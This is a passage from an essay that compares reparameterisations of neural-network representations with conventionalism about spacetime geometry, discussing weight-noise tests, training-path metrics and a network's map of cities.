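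Everyone agrees on the order of a network's layers, just as everyone in Newton's universe agrees on the order of events. This order does not restrict how activations are arranged within a layer. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues work on one layer at a time and respect the order of the computation, yet they can fit almost any algorithm.

The order of the layers does exclude one kind of rival. Mulder notes that theorem θ is so general that a duration in one geometry may be a length in another. The equivalent in a network would be a map that mixed activations from different layers, which these alignment maps are not allowed to do.

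A defender of the comparison could also point out that a network's wiring works rather like a light cone. Suppose each unit in an image network reads only the unit at the same position in the previous layer and that unit's two immediate neighbours. A change to one pixel then spreads at most one position per layer, so it takes at least ten layers to reach a unit ten positions away. In a language model that reads left to right, a word can affect only its own activations and those of later words.

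Light cones limit what can affect what, and they also determine the whole spacetime metric except for the factor Ω. A network's wiring determines which units can influence one another, but not how far apart two patterns of activation are. Unlike light cones and the spacetime metric, the wiring and the metric on activations belong to different spaces.

The theorems from physics do not carry over directly, because they concern moving bodies. Two stones that leave the same place with different velocities follow different paths, so predicting where each will go requires both its position and its velocity. A connection determines when a velocity stays the same, and the forces in the theorems depend on velocity. If each layer of a network takes input only from the one before, the current layer's activations determine everything that follows, so there is no separate velocity for a connection to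 compare or for a force to depend on. Layers can also differ in their number of units, in which case there is no single space for a path to run through.

One could try to adapt the theorems to a transformer by treating depth as time, since the residual stream has the same number of activations at every depth. This would require a rule for which sequences of activations count as straight, but the network computes its outputs without one. It is easier to transfer the general method, which is to specify which compensating changes are allowed and then prove which alternatives they can support. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues did this for ReLU layers without using relativity.

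### Evidence beyond the outputs

The laws of physics apply to every possible experiment, including those that overheat or break the apparatus. If two theories predict the same results for all of them, no test can tell the theories apart. A network's input-output function covers every input, but not what happens if someone damages the weights or trains the network further. Networks that behave identically can therefore be easier to tell apart than rival geometries.

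Braun and colleagues showed that adding noise to the weights is one such test. Both small networks multiply their input by 4, but the noise caused larger errors in the one with weights of 8 and ½ than in the one with two weights of 2.

However, this result depends on the choice to make the noise equally large in every weight. Multiplying one of the second network's weights by 4 and dividing the other by 4 gives the first network. If we scale the first network's noise in the same way, its standard deviation changes from 0.1 in both weights to 0.4 for the weight of 8 and 0.025 for the weight of ½. Both networks then have the same average squared error, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

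Some hardware might produce noise of this kind, which would then serve the same purpose as a rigid rod. Rounding errors would not, because they are roughly proportional to the size of the number and so affect the two networks about equally.

Evidence from training raises the same problem. A small change δθ to the weights changes a layer's activations by about Jδθ, where J records how each activation responds to each weight. By Pythagoras's rule, the squared length of this change is δθᵀJᵀJδθ. Cain shows that after a reparameterisation of the activations by D, it becomes

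δθᵀJᵀDᵀDJδθ.

So how far a given training step seems to move a representation depends on the coordinates.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) measured the size of this effect in ten short training runs on the parity task. After the runs were recorded, each unit in the last hidden layer was multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and the output weights were adjusted to match. The outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the representation's path during training became about 5% shorter on average, and the direct distance from start to finish became 7% shorter. The ratio of the two, which measures how winding the path was, rose by 2.4%. Reordering or rotating the units changed neither the two lengths nor their ratio.

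These were the same training runs in different coordinates. Training afresh from the rescaled weights would produce a different run, unless someone also adjusted the training algorithm. Even a real difference may have little to do with what a network represents. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites an example by Dinh and colleagues, who rescaled a network without changing its function. This changed its sharpness, a measure of how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their trained values, but not how well it generalised.

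One could also reply that physics has something similar to retraining, because physicists modify their theories. The actions of general relativity and its teleparallel equivalent differ only by a boundary term, since T = −R + a divergence. Suppose a physicist adds a small multiple of R² to the first action and the same multiple of T² to the second. T² contains the product of R and the divergence. This product is not a divergence, so it affects the field equations. The modified theories make different predictions, much as two networks with identical behaviour can behave differently after the same correction.

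This reply is limited because modifying a theory does not modify the world. The result is evidence only if nature turns out to follow one of the new theories. An engineer who retrains a network, however, changes the thing she is studying and can observe what happens. If she extended the meaning of "behaviour" to include a network's response to every possible change to its weights, behaviour would include so much information about the internals that it would hardly be a separate kind of evidence.

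### A map can be wrong

A network's map of the cities represents the Earth, so it can be inaccurate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues stress that a model may use representations or computations unlike the processes that generated its training data. They conclude that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers should test independently with new data or experiments. This is easy for cities, because surveyors have already located them, but physicists have no separate survey of spacetime to check their measurements against.

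If we use this advantage to choose between descriptions of network B, by preferring the metric that makes its map accurate, our choice of metric can hide errors in the map. Three cities have three distances between them, and a metric that is the same everywhere on a plane has three adjustable numbers. So for any three points in a two-unit layer that do not lie on a line, some metric makes the distances between them exactly match those between the cities.

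A fourth city can reveal a mistake in the layout. Let city S lie 300 km east and 400 km north of P, so that P, Q, S and R form a rectangle. If network B stores S at (6, 4) instead of the correct (9, 4), the midpoint of P and S in its layout is (3, 2), while the midpoint of Q and R is (4.5, 2). These should be the same point, because the diagonals of a rectangle cross at their midpoints. No metric that is the same everywhere can remove this error, because all such metrics give the same midpoints. A metric that varies from place to place could remove it, but such a metric can make any layout accurate, provided that no two cities share a point.

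The network would also print 447 km for the distance from P to S, which is actually 500 km. The answer is wrong under every description, but the cause of the error depends on the description. Either the map has S in the wrong place, or the map is accurate but curved and the later weights process it as if it were flat. This is the same trade-off as the one between geometry and force, but here it determines which part of the network we blame for the mistake.

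One could defend the comparison by pairing different things. A physicist's theory of spacetime can be mistaken, though spacetime itself cannot, so the theory would correspond to a researcher's account of a network, and spacetime to the network itself. Grimmer goes further and suggests that the spacetimes in our theories are only an aspect of how we represent the world, a convenient way to codify the behaviour of matter. If we treated networks as Reichenbach treated geometry, we would say that activations represent nothing in particular until a researcher chooses how to read them.

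That is harder to accept for a map of cities, because cities have the same positions however anyone reads a network. But those positions determine only what an accurate map of the Earth would look like, not whether a given pattern of activations is a map of the Earth. Park trained the networks only on distances, and a mirror image of the Earth would have the same distances and so produce the same networks. If their maps are of the Earth and not of its mirror image, that is because the training data came from the Earth, which nobody can tell from the weights.
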